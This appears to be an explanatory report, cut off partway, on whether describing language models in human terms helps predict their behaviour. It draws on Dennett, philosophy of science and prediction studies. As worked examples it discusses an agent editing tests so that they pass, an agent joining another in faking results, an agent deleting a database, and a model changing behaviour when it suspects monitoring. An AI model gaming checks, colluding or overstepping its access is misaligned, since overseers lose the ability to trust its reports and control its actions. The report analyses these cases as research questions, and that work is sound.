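# Does Describing Language Models in Human Terms Help Predict What They Do?

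## Language models and the human terms used for them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People who build, study and use the models routinely describe them with words that normally apply to people. They say a model "knows" a fact, "hallucinates" a citation, "wants" to please, or "panics" and deletes a database. Psychologists call this habit anthropomorphism, and very little is needed to prompt it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people watched an animation of plain triangles and circles and saw pursuit, conflict and fear.

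Some writers think human terms help people anticipate what a language model will do. Others think the terms mislead people, and that describing the software and its training would work better. Knowing roughly how developers make a language model makes this dispute easier to follow.

### Training, assistants and agents

*Mathematics of LLMs 2026* (2026), an explainer that deliberately avoids human terms, defines a language model as a system that takes some text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of alternatives. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating these steps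 can produce a whole essay.

The probabilities come from pre-training. Developers collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and have the model guess each token from the tokens before it. At first the guesses are useless. A training program measures how little probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to shrink that error. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

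−Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where x_t is the token at position t. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood fitting. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, spells out what it implies: fitting pushes the model towards the distribution of text in its training corpus, and a prompt acts as a condition, so that the output is a sample of the text likely to come after that prompt.

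The result is a base model, which only continues text. Goedecke points out in *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs* (2025) that if a user types a question, the model may answer it or carry on with more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and developers adjust it to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. In mathematics and programming, where software can check a result, developers can reward correct results directly.

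Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this text is called the chain of thought. Researchers first obtained it by putting examples solved step by step in the prompt, and found that models then did better on problems with several steps. A few months later, others found that just an instruction such as "think step by step" also helped. The model produces the chain of thought in the same way as any other text, though it reads like a person thinking aloud.

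An agent is a language model with a "harness" that lets it act. Farrell (2026), in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, describes the harness as ordinary computer programs that take instructions from the model's text and report what happened. For example, the model might write a command to run a test. The harness runs it and adds the error message to the text, and the model continues from there. If this loop repeats enough times, the agent can write a working program or break into someone else's server.

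### What "the model wants" can mean

Suppose an agent is asked to fix a program until its tests pass, and it edits the tests instead. An engineer who says the model "wanted to pass the tests" could mean three different things.

Someone who describes a language model in human terms may be using shorthand, and may mean it no more literally than someone who complains that the printer hates him. The description can be apt or clumsy, but nothing that happens later will prove it wrong.

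She may be using the word to predict what the agent will do. If the agent's goal is to pass the tests, it should try another way once she locks the test files, and it should leave the tests alone when properly fixing the code is easier. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting a system's behavior the intentional stance. It requires no view about what goes on inside the system, but its predictions can be wrong. The agent might stop when the files are locked, or it might keep trying to edit them.

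Or she may mean literally that the model has a desire, as a person does. Whether this is true doesn't depend on how well anyone can predict the model's behavior, since pretending that a system has desires can produce good predictions even if it has none. Freire and colleagues make a similar distinction: they accept that current systems support functional, "as-if" descriptions in terms of goals or memory, but treat understanding and consciousness as separate questions that need their own evidence.

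This report is about whether describing a language model in human terms helps predict what it does. The evidence on prediction does not settle whether the model has a mind.

Human terms also come in different strengths. Agent-like language ascribes goals, beliefs and plans, and stops there. Fully anthropomorphic language adds feelings and a human personality. A mechanical description has no mental words in it and refers to training data, objective, architecture or software set-up. Here is the episode with the tests in each style:

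- Anthropomorphic: "The model got frustrated with the failing tests and decided to cheat."
- Agent-like: "The model had the goal of making the tests pass, and it edited them because that was the shortest way to the goal."
- Mechanical: "Training had rewarded outputs after which tests passed, and with a failing test and write access in its input, the model gave high probability to an edit of the test file."

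These sentences lead to different expectations. Frustration builds up, so someone who thinks the model is frustrated will expect more cheating after a long run of failures or a rude message. Someone who thinks it has a goal will expect it to keep pursuing that goal by other means. On the mechanical account, the edit should be more common in settings like those where training rewarded it than elsewhere.

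### How common the language is among researchers

Specialists talk this way too, and increasingly so. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured the habit in research abstracts with a tool called AnthroScore. The tool hides the word for the system in a sentence (for instance "the model" in "the model struggles with long inputs") and uses RoBERTa, a small language model that fills in blanks, to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. The score is

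A = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)].

If "he" and "she" together get a probability of 0.3 and "it" gets 0.2, the score is log 1.5, which is above zero, so the sentence counts as anthropomorphic. An abstract counts as anthropomorphic if it contains at least one such sentence.

Ibrahim and Cheng applied this to 158,847 computer science preprints from 2023 and 2024 that mention a system, network or model. The share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers on large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In the ACL Anthology, an older collection of papers on language technology, the share rose from 5% to 11% between 2007 and 2022. Anthology papers on interpretability, ethics and dialogue had the highest rates, and those on classical subjects such as syntax had the lowest.

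The direction of these figures is more reliable than their exact values, because the paper's own chart of the preprints has an axis from 12% to 30%, which does not fit the percentages in the text. Anthropomorphic sentences are also hard to detect automatically. In *Learn, Achieve, Predict, Propose, Forget, Suffer*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to find such sentences about language models. It reached an F1 score of 0.564, where 1 would mean that it caught every anthropomorphic sentence and flagged no others. They also found that people were more likely to judge a sentence anthropomorphic if it contained words such as "learn", "predict" and "can", so by that standard even "it only predicts the next word" is not entirely free of human terms.

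Ibrahim and Cheng worry more about five assumptions they see behind the words than about the words themselves. One is that human-like methods are the best way to train a model, which leads researchers to prefer word-like tokens to raw bytes, and reasoning in sentences to reasoning in the model's internal numerical states. Another is that a safe model must reason about human values, when engineers could instead specify limits on its outputs. Researchers also assume that tests written for people measure what a model can do, and that if a model's outputs are human-like, its intentions and fault should be judged as a person's would be. The last assumption is that using a model should resemble talking with a person, although structured inputs often give better results.

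The assumptions about tests and intentions affect predictions most directly. An employer can infer a good deal about a human candidate from an exam result because human abilities are correlated in familiar ways, but a model's abilities may be correlated differently. A researcher who attributes a model's false statement to an intention to deceive will expect more deception in other situations where it would help the model, while one who interprets the statement as role-play will expect such statements to vary with the context.

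Ibrahim and Cheng concede that human analogies helped to produce instruction-tuning and chain-of-thought prompting, and that some human framing may be unavoidable for systems that learn from human text. They ask for "a both-and, rather than an either-or approach". Their evidence concerns research directions that the field has neglected, which is a reason to look at alternatives but does not show that people who think in human terms forecast badly.

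### The case for mechanical terms, and a reply

Halvar Flake's *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025) argues for describing language models in mechanical terms. Flake treats each word as a point in a high-dimensional space and a text as a path through it. The model takes the recent path and calculates probabilities for the next point. Developers want it to avoid certain paths, but they can describe these only by example. Safety then becomes the mathematical problem of bounding the probability of undesirable sequences. The probability of any single sequence is easy to compute, but nobody knows how to add up the probabilities of all the undesirable ones. Flake thinks that talk of "ethical constraints" or of harmful actions in pursuit of goals hides this difficulty. He finds it as odd to ask whether such a function might wake up as to ask this of a weather simulation.

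This is clearer because it names a quantity that someone could try to measure, but it is less useful as a guide to behaviour. Flake says of a random sequence generator with access to a computer's command line that "literally anything can happen". That is true, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the system will do. Finding the exact probability of an output requires running the model on the exact input. An engineer who wants to know how an agent will handle next month's work needs a summary much shorter than the computation, and human terms could provide one.

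In his reply, Goedecke agrees with Flake that language models predict sequences and that brains are far more complicated. But he objects that most people only use an assistant, never a base model, and that post-training has narrowed the assistant's output to the kind of text that a single personality might write. (Researchers have since developed a similar idea, called the persona selection model.) He compares two OpenAI models of the time, 4o and o3, and argues that calling 4o more "obsequious" is a compact way to report a real difference. One could say instead that 4o more often produces sequences that readers would judge obsequious, but nobody insists on that precision when describing characters in a television drama.

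So far, Goedecke's argument defends human terms as shorthand. It becomes a claim about prediction only if the traits that go together in obsequious people also go together in the model. In that case, a user who has seen 4o flatter a bad poem should expect it to give way on a point of fact or praise a reckless business plan. Goedecke observes that assistants are consistent across hundreds of conversations, which makes this plausible, but he offers no test. He also makes a moral argument that does not depend on whether human terms help with prediction. People have often been wrong to deny inner lives to animals and to one another, so he thinks it is wiser to err on the side of empathy.

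### Proposals to change the vocabulary

The linguist Emily Bender and the computing researcher Nanna Inie want to replace the human terms. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), they suggest "success condition" for "goal", "undesirable output" for "hallucination", "conversation simulator" for "chatbot", and "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" for "AI agent". They advise writers to describe what people use a system to do, and to attribute thinking and agency only to the people.

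Some of these substitutions change what one would expect. A goal, if the model has one, might carry over into other situations, but a success condition belongs to whoever set the task and doesn't imply anything about what the system will do afterward. Calling a hallucination an undesirable output loses information, because that term also covers insults and broken tables, while a user warned about hallucinations at least knows to check the citations. Bender and Inie defend this choice by arguing that desirable and undesirable outputs do not differ fundamentally within the system. That is a factual claim, and measurements inside a model could contradict it.

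In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) argue that human terms oversell products, encourage misplaced trust and let developers escape blame for what their systems produce. They also revive an older objection about explanation. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND that assume a routine does what the programmer still has to show it does. He suggested calling the routine G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood.

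The Associated Press (AP) gives journalists similar advice. On 23 September 2026, its Stylebook account posted that "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand" and told writers to avoid language that gives them human characteristics. The agency had given much the same guidance in its first chapter on AI, which Meir announced in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* and Fortune (2023) reported in August 2023. The 2026 post drew angry replies, which Landymore (2026) collected in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown Because the Associated Press Stylebook Clarifies*. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, replied that people use mental words all the time "without literal commitment", while Dean Ball of OpenAI replied that AIs clearly do think and understand. The agency and Ball disagreed about whether such words are literally true of AI, and Shevlin defended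 them as shorthand, but none of them discussed whether the words help anyone forecast what a system will do. The agency does use some agent-like terms itself. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, reports that the Stylebook's May 2026 edition describes AI agents as systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution.

### Models as condensed written culture

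Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi see a large model as a way for people to draw on what others have written down, rather than as a mind, and they group it with libraries, markets and bureaucracies. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) present this view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, and Shalizi credits the underlying idea to Gopnik. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to see models as self-motivated agents in the making. Shalizi and Farrell (2026), in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, contrast their view with two others, that AI is a coming machine god and that it is a "stochastic parrot" fit for little more than spellchecking.

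Their favourite comparison is with oral epic. Singers in the Homeric tradition learned names, set phrases and standard situations, and used them to build the song afresh at each performance instead of memorising many thousands of lines. A language model has absorbed such conventions from an enormous range of written culture, and a harness turns the story it produces into actions in the world.

This view leads to testable predictions. Farrell and Shalizi point out that a statistical model achieves good average performance by doing worse in rare situations, so a language model should do worse where its training text is sparse, possibly without any sign of error. Farrell also draws on Murray Shanahan and colleagues' account of models as role-players with a stock of familiar characters and plots. If that account is right, an agent's behaviour should follow whatever story its instructions and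 circumstances resemble. Anyone who predicts behaviour on that basis will again be talking about characters and motives, although the motives belong to a character in a text.

Shalizi goes further in his 2025 essay and denies that language models have goals even in the way that a thermostat does. This view fits a model that merely continues a text, but it is harder to defend for an agent. A thermostat seems to have a goal because it measures the temperature and corrects for it, and an agent's harness gives the model the same kind of feedback.

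### Objections about prediction and objections about responsibility

Much of the criticism of human terms is not about prediction. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that such language in policy can shift perceived agency away from developers and the institutions that deploy their systems. Freire and colleagues list twenty-one concerns, including emotional and institutional risks and mistaken beliefs about what systems can do. In one post, Flake says that human terms muddle engineers' analysis of their own systems, which bears on prediction. He also makes a complaint unrelated to prediction, that the terms make the technology seem "mysterious, scary, and magical" to the public.

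This report covers only the objections about prediction. The others may be sound even if describing models as agents predicts their behavior perfectly. For example, a bank that says its model "decided" to refuse a loan may be using the word to avoid responsibility, even if thinking of the model that way helps its staff predict the next refusal.

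## When an explanation counts as a prediction

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett illustrates the intentional stance with a game against a chess computer. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he describes three ways a human opponent might try to work out the computer's next move.

The opponent could take the physical stance and predict the computer's move by using the laws of nature to trace the electrical signals through every component. This would work in principle, but the calculation would take far too long. People therefore use the physical stance mostly for breakdowns, such as when the computer doesn't respond because nobody has plugged it in.

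Someone playing chess against a computer could take the design stance, which means ignoring what the machine is made of and assuming that each part works as designed. A person who knows that a typewriter has a margin bell can predict when it will ring without knowing any metallurgy. Similarly, a player who knows the chess program can work out the computer's move by following the program's instructions.

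Or he could take the intentional stance. He assumes that the computer has the goal of checkmate and information about where the pieces are, and he expects it to make the best move given both. Dennett thought this was already the only practical method against the best programs of 1971, because even their designers could no longer predict them from the design stance.

People can take all three stances towards a language model. Engineers take the physical stance when a chip overheats. Most mechanical descriptions belong to the design stance, from working through the model's arithmetic on an exact input to making a rough forecast from what post-training rewarded. Someone takes the intentional stance when they expect an agent to find another way to pass its tests after an engineer locks the test files.

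Dennett's justification for treating the chess computer as rational is that the predictions come true often enough to be useful. He calls the choice of stance "pragmatic" and sees no inconsistency in switching: the same person can predict the computer's moves from its goals during a game and study its program when redesigning it. Nor does he care whether people call what they ascribe "beliefs" or "information", since they do the same calculation either way. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), turns this point into satire. Her speaker gives up the word "beliefs" for one cautious substitute after another, gets as far as "pseudo-probability vectors", and is still describing the same study. (Dennett later made a further claim, about minds: that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably is a believer in the fullest sense.)

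Dennett expects the intentional stance to be useful where a system is probably well designed for its goals and other ways of predicting it are impractical. For example, if explorers on a distant planet found creatures shaped by natural selection, they could assume that the creatures notice and avoid dangers, however strange the creatures looked. This kind of description corresponds to agent-like language. Dennett calls it "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because it carries over only rationality, perception and action, and no human feelings or foibles.

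In chess the rules fix the goal, but a language model's goal is much less clear because pre-training, post-training and the user's instructions each point to a different one. In *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers* (2026), Hullman discusses a proposal by the philosopher Keith Frankish. Frankish would ascribe to a chatbot only the desire to play the conversational game that its developers trained it to play. He would not ascribe communicative desires to it, such as a wish to tell people something. If a model facing retirement asks for a blog of its own, he would take the request as a move in that game. Someone who thought the model wanted to reach readers would expect it to pursue that goal elsewhere too, perhaps by misusing a publishing tool it was given for another task. Both take the intentional stance, but they disagree about what the model will do.

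### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses a set of pictures to answer the worry that beliefs and desires are just convenient fictions if they are justified only by helping with prediction. Each picture has 900 dots and began as the same row of alternating black and white squares, each square ten dots wide. A program then added random noise, 1% in one picture, 10% in another and as much as 50% in a third.

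For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a full list. Sending a picture of squares dot by dot, for example, takes 900 bits. With 1% noise, the sender can use far fewer by describing the squares and then listing the nine or so dots that are wrong. That list takes about 90 bits, since ten bits are enough to give a dot's position. With 50% noise, the squares have vanished and the sender has to transmit all 900 bits. Dennett holds that beliefs and desires are real patterns in people's behaviour in this sense, though he accepts that such descriptions leave errors. Two observers can even see different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, and both can win bets with them.

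This suggests a test for Goedecke's claim that 4o was "obsequious". The word describes a real pattern if someone told only that 4o is obsequious predicts its next replies better than someone who wasn't told.

An explanation counts as a prediction only if it improves on what people would have expected anyway. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Stephen Stich reads Dennett as counting any object as an intentional system if assuming that it is rational usefully predicts its behaviour. Dennett once considered a lectern, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. That description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but everyone would have expected this without it.

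### A reason for every result

A more serious worry is that people can find a rational story for almost any behaviour once they have seen it. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner suspected that claims about beliefs and desires fit the data too easily. Dennett compares this complaint to Molière's joke about a doctor who says a sleeping powder works because it has the power to cause sleep.

Dennett also observes that when someone behaves unexpectedly, we rarely conclude that he is irrational. We suppose that he had not heard, or that he cared more about something else than we thought. An engineer can explain an agent's behavior in the same way. If it edits the tests, she can say that it wanted to pass them. If it leaves them alone, she can say that it wanted to pass them but suspected that someone was watching. Because she can adjust both the belief and the desire, no single result forces her to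 give up her explanation.

But she could have committed herself in advance, and Dennett gives an example of how. A mouse has learned to get food by taking four steps forward and pressing a bar with its nose. Someone then moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse has learned only a sequence of movements, it should take four steps and poke its nose into empty air. If it wants food and believes that pressing the bar will bring some, it should take a fifth step. Dennett is confident that it will take the fifth step. The example is useful because the two descriptions lead to different expectations, and anyone can write both down before moving the bar.

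Even a successful prediction of this kind doesn't show how the behaviour is produced. Dennett would bet that more than nine hundred of a thousand American mathematicians would say that seven times five is thirty-five, and he would expect the same of Martians. The bet is safe because it assumes only that they are competent, so winning it reveals nothing about how their brains work. Similarly, an agent that takes the equivalent of the fifth step behaves as if it had a goal, whatever the mechanism inside the model. Dennett calls talk of goals and messages in a scientific theory a loan of intelligence, meaning that scientists must eventually explain the mechanism.

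### Why predictions count for more

Many philosophers of science think a result supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone built the theory to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the argument back to the nineteenth century. The view's best-known defender is Karl Popper, who complained that followers of Freud and Marx could explain any conceivable event. Relativity impressed him because its supporters had predicted what astronomers would observe and could have been wrong. Popper thought a confirmation should count only if it came from a risky prediction, one that people who didn't know the theory would have expected to fail. "The assistant will write a poem when a user asks for one" is not risky, because everyone already expects it.

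Imre Lakatos paid more attention to what happens after a prediction fails. Scientists seldom abandon a theory at once, but keep its "hard core" and adjust the assumptions around it, which he called the "protective belt". Lakatos thought this was legitimate as long as the adjustments led to new predictions and some of those came true. For example, Wolfgang Pauli proposed an undetected particle, the neutrino, in 1930 to preserve the conservation of energy. It looked like a makeshift fix, but physicists detected it in 1956.

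"It suspected that someone was watching" is the same sort of assumption, and it protects the claim that the agent wants to pass the tests. It becomes acceptable if someone uses it to predict that the agent will edit the tests when nothing in its input suggests monitoring, and then checks. Raphaël Millière has raised a similar question about what agents in a security incident would have done with different beliefs. Defenders of the idea that a model plays a character may be tempted to protect it in the same way, because they can always say that the model switched to another character.

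John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes both doubted that prediction matters in itself. Mill thought successful predictions were good for impressing the ignorant. Keynes argued that a hypothesis gains nothing from being proposed before the data are seen. In his view, such a hypothesis usually has other support, and that support makes it more credible.

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows why it can matter that someone forecast a result before it was known. One person sees the results of 99 coin tosses, recites them, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all hundred results before anyone tosses the coin, also with heads for the hundredth, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Only the second person gives us good reason to expect heads. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is 1 in 2^99, or about 1 in 6 × 10^29, so the second person almost certainly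 has some method. Her success is evidence about how she made the forecast, a conclusion compatible with much of what Keynes said.

In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) trace the problem with accommodation, which means fitting a theory to data already known, to overfitting. An overfitted theory matches the accidents in a set of data as well as the regularities. A curve that is wiggly enough can pass through every point on a graph and still be badly wrong about the next one. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when the person using it fails to guard against overfitting.

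Statisticians have ways to guard against it. One is the Akaike criterion, which scores a model by

log L − k,

where L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Each extra parameter has to improve the fit enough to pay for itself. John Norton, in his chapter *Model Selection*, explains that the danger of overfitting grows with the range of hypotheses that a model allows. Human-like stories allow an enormous range. A storyteller can adjust the desire, the belief, the mood and the character, and nobody subtracts a point for each adjustment. If she commits herself beforehand, she can't fit her story to accidents that haven't happened yet.

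Timing matters less in Deborah Mayo's account of severe tests, which dates from the 1990s. A claim passes a severe test if the result fits the claim and would very probably have fit it less well had the claim been false. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it wants to keep running, and it answers yes. The answer fits the claim that the model wants to keep running. But a model that was only imitating robots in science fiction would probably have answered yes too, so the claim has not passed a severe test.

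Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, apply this standard to claims about models' beliefs. Researchers often look for beliefs with a probe, a small classifier trained to tell true sentences from false ones using only the model's internal activity. In one case, critics showed that a probe which worked on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones, so it had not found a general representation of truth. Friedman and Duede add that current probes can't rule out the possibility that a model merely accepts a claim, treating it as good enough to act on without believing it. Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, while acceptance should vary with what is at stake. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the stakes, keep the evidence fixed, and observe the model's behavior.

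### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent is working alongside a second agent, which has found a way to fake its results and offers to share the method. Researchers will record whether the first agent joins in, refuses, or reports the second to the people in charge. They have three accounts to compare.

The score-seeking hypothesis, which is agent-like, is that the agent's goal is a high score and it will take the easiest route there, so it will probably join in. The flexible story is that the agent will react as a person would. Some people give in to pressure from colleagues, some stay out of trouble and some tell the boss, so anyone applying this story honestly has to treat the three outcomes as equally likely. The training hypothesis, a mechanical alternative, is that post-training rewarded refusals and warnings in text that resembled misconduct, so refusing and reporting are both more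 likely than joining in.

If the researchers start by thinking the three accounts equally likely, Bayes' rule tells them how much to believe each one afterwards. They multiply an account's starting probability by the probability it gave to the actual result, then divide by the total for all three accounts:

P(account | result) = P(result | account) × P(account) / total.

| Account | Joins in | Refuses | Reports | Belief after "joins in" | Belief after "refuses" |
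|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-seeking hypothesis | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Flexible story | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Training hypothesis | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.48 |

Since the starting probabilities are equal, they cancel out. If the agent joins in, the probability of the score-seeking hypothesis becomes 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.33 + 0.2) = 0.60. If it refuses, the probability falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.33 + 0.4) = 0.12. "Reports" would give the same figures as "refuses".

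The flexible story never becomes very improbable, and after a refusal its probability rises slightly, from 0.33 to 0.40. But it never becomes the most probable account, because one of the more specific accounts always gives the observed result a higher probability.

Suppose the agent joins in, and someone who favours the flexible story explains afterwards that this was to be expected, because people go along with their colleagues. He is now treating the story as though it had given "joins in" a probability of 0.8. If the researchers put that number into the formula, the training hypothesis gets 0.11 and the flexible story gets 0.44, the same as the score-seeking hypothesis, whose prediction could have turned out wrong.

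The storyteller would have done even better if the agent had refused. He would have explained that conscientious people don't cheat, claimed 0.8 for "refuses", and come out at 0.62, well ahead of the training hypothesis at 0.31. If the agent had reported its colleague, he could have told a third story about whistle-blowers. Across the three stories, he claims a probability of 0.8 for each of three mutually exclusive outcomes. That adds up to 2.4, and the total can't be more than 1, but readers can't notice this because they see only one of the stories.

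Someone who explains a result after seeing it may sincerely believe he predicted it, because a good explanation easily feels like something one expected all along. It is more serious when a scientist knowingly makes a false claim of prediction. *State of the field*, a survey of why novel predictions matter, quotes Michael Gardner's view that lying about whether one predicted a result or only fitted an explanation to it afterward resembles fabricating data.

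Mechanical explanations can be just as flexible. "It produced a likely continuation of its input" fits joining in, refusing and reporting equally well, and someone can say "the training data must have contained something similar" after any result. The training hypothesis in the example gets its 0.48 because its supporters said beforehand which outcomes the training had made more likely.

### When a known result can still count

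Some results known before a theory was proposed are still good evidence for it, so a rule that counts only new results would be too strict. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein did not use this fact to construct general relativity, yet the extra shift followed from the theory, and physicists rightly took it as strong support. Philosophers call evidence "use-novel" when it was already known but the theorist did not build the theory to fit it.

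Evidence used to build a hypothesis can sometimes support it. Colin Howson's example is an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. Someone draws a large number of tickets, putting each one back, and finds that 30% are black. She then proposes that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. The data support her hypothesis very well because she already had good reason to trust the statistical model and had only one number to estimate. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, Dellsén (2025) argues that accommodation, which means building a hypothesis to fit known evidence, even has an advantage of its own.

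Experiments on language models seldom resemble Howson's urn. Researchers have no agreed model of how an agent's goals produce its behaviour, and they can adjust far more than one number. An already published result can still help to test an account if the account's supporters developed it for other reasons and it gives a definite prediction without any adjustment. One way to check whether it does is to describe the experiment to people who don't know the result and ask each of them to predict it using the account.

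### Four questions for the evidence

These arguments suggest four questions to ask whenever someone cites a language model's behaviour in support of a description of it.

1. Did someone fix the claim before knowing the result? If not, was the claim at least built without using the result?
2. Did a rival description lead to a different expectation? If score-seeking and training both made it likely that the agent would join in, its joining in would not help anyone choose between them.
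3. Could the result have contradicted the claim? This requires the person making it to name at least one possible outcome that would have counted against it.
4. Did the researchers score the result without reinterpreting it? They can change the claim, as the storyteller did, but they can also relabel the outcome, for instance by deciding that a half-hearted refusal was really a way of joining in.

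An experiment can do well on some of these and badly on others. A team may register its prediction in advance but forget to consider a rival. Another may compare two sharp rivals but choose them after looking at the data. Both kinds of evidence are weaker but still have some value.

### De Wynter's objection

Adrian de Wynter (2026) argues in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* that researchers who start by assuming such attributes can reach only circular or uninformative conclusions. If this is right, many experiments on human-like traits could not answer these questions. The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats* explains the reasoning. Suppose a researcher assumes a model can feel fear and designs an experiment to show it. If the experiment succeeds, she has concluded what she assumed. If it fails, she can't tell whether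 the assumption or the experiment was wrong. De Wynter thinks that assuming a trait is absent causes the same problem.

De Wynter's title refers to a very small neural network he built in the map editor of the strategy game Age of Empires II, where a goat standing on grass means 0 and a goat standing on a bridge means 1. The network learned the logical function AND. He also proves that an idealised version of the game could carry out any computation, including a language model's. A language model run this way would give the same replies, but hardly anyone would feel understood by the goats. De Wynter concludes that how human a model seems depends partly on how it is presented, and that researchers need explicit criteria for what they measure.

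This is a good reason to distrust impressions, but it doesn't affect predictions about behaviour. If a model running on ordinary chips would edit the tests, a perfect copy made of goats would edit them too. Dennett had already said that the intentional stance works whatever a system is made of.

The charge of circularity is correct for a researcher who treats her assumption as certain. If she gives the score-seeking hypothesis a starting probability of 1, she will still give it 1 after a refusal, so the experiment is pointless for her. But the researchers in the example only had to suppose that the hypothesis was true to work out what it implied. They gave it a starting probability of one third, and the result could move that to 0.60 or 0.12.

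The complaint about negative results is partly right, because an experiment can fail through a flaw in its design, and this possibility makes a negative result weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the set-up was faulty, for instance because the agent never received its colleague's offer properly, and that in this case all three outcomes are equally likely whatever the agent is like. Under the score-seeking hypothesis, the probability of "refuses" is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.15. After a refusal, the probability of the hypothesis falls from 0.33 to 0.17, whereas with a sound experiment it would have fallen to 0.12. The refusal still counts against the hypothesis, and the researchers could learn more by checking that the agent received the offer.

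De Wynter also surveyed 315 papers, using a language model to filter them. He found that 57% assumed human-like traits in their premises. Of the 47 papers that made such traits their subject, 77% concluded that models have them. The 57% figure relies on a broad definition, because his instructions counted a paper as assuming a trait even if it only asked whether models have it. The 77% figure is a more credible warning, although it could reflect biased methods, a reluctance to publish negative results, or real traits.

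De Wynter proposes a "null" assumption as a remedy. Researchers should measure what a model does under stated conditions, without treating the result as evidence for or against understanding or fear. This would help with the third and fourth questions, since a result stated in plain behavioural terms is harder to reinterpret. But it does not predict what the model will do under new conditions. That requires generalising from the old ones, and attributing a goal to the model is one way to do so.

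### Mistakes about animals

Researchers in animal behaviour have had this argument for more than a century. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions whose answers they didn't know, and the horse usually got them wrong. Hans also did badly when he couldn't see the questioner. He was watching for slight movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number of taps. If he had been doing arithmetic, the questioner's ignorance would have made no difference.

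In 1894, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan recommended against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. De Wynter ends his paper with a version of Morgan's canon for machines. The rule is a sensible protection against stories like the one about Hans, but it only helps decide which explanation to try first. It is also hard to apply to a language model, because it is unclear whether pursuing a goal is "higher" than imitating a character who pursues one. Pfungst not only preferred the simpler explanation but also found conditions in which the two explanations predicted different results.

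Caution about human terms can also lead to mistakes. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see human-like traits in animals that have them. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) links it to a remark by the ethologist Robert Hinde, who thought that fear of anthropomorphism had led his colleagues to reject many interesting phenomena. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI research. It agrees that researchers should choose their words carefully, but argues that many strong objections to human terms rest on misconceptions about both people and models. It cites evidence that models of the usual type also optimise instrumental objectives. A researcher who rules out goals from the start has no reason to test for them.

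## Studies of how well people predict language models

Economists and computer scientists have asked thousands of members of the public to predict what a language model will do, then run the model to check. In some cases they paid people for accuracy. They mainly wanted to know whether people expect a model to succeed and fail where a person would, and whether that expectation makes their predictions less accurate.

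### From one answer to the next

If someone can answer a college physics question, we can infer that they can almost certainly do elementary arithmetic. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines whether people make such inferences about language models and whether the inferences are right.

The participants, from the paid survey site Prolific, first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and ranged from law and chemistry to puzzles about people swapping places. The survey did not name any model and yielded 18,972 examples.

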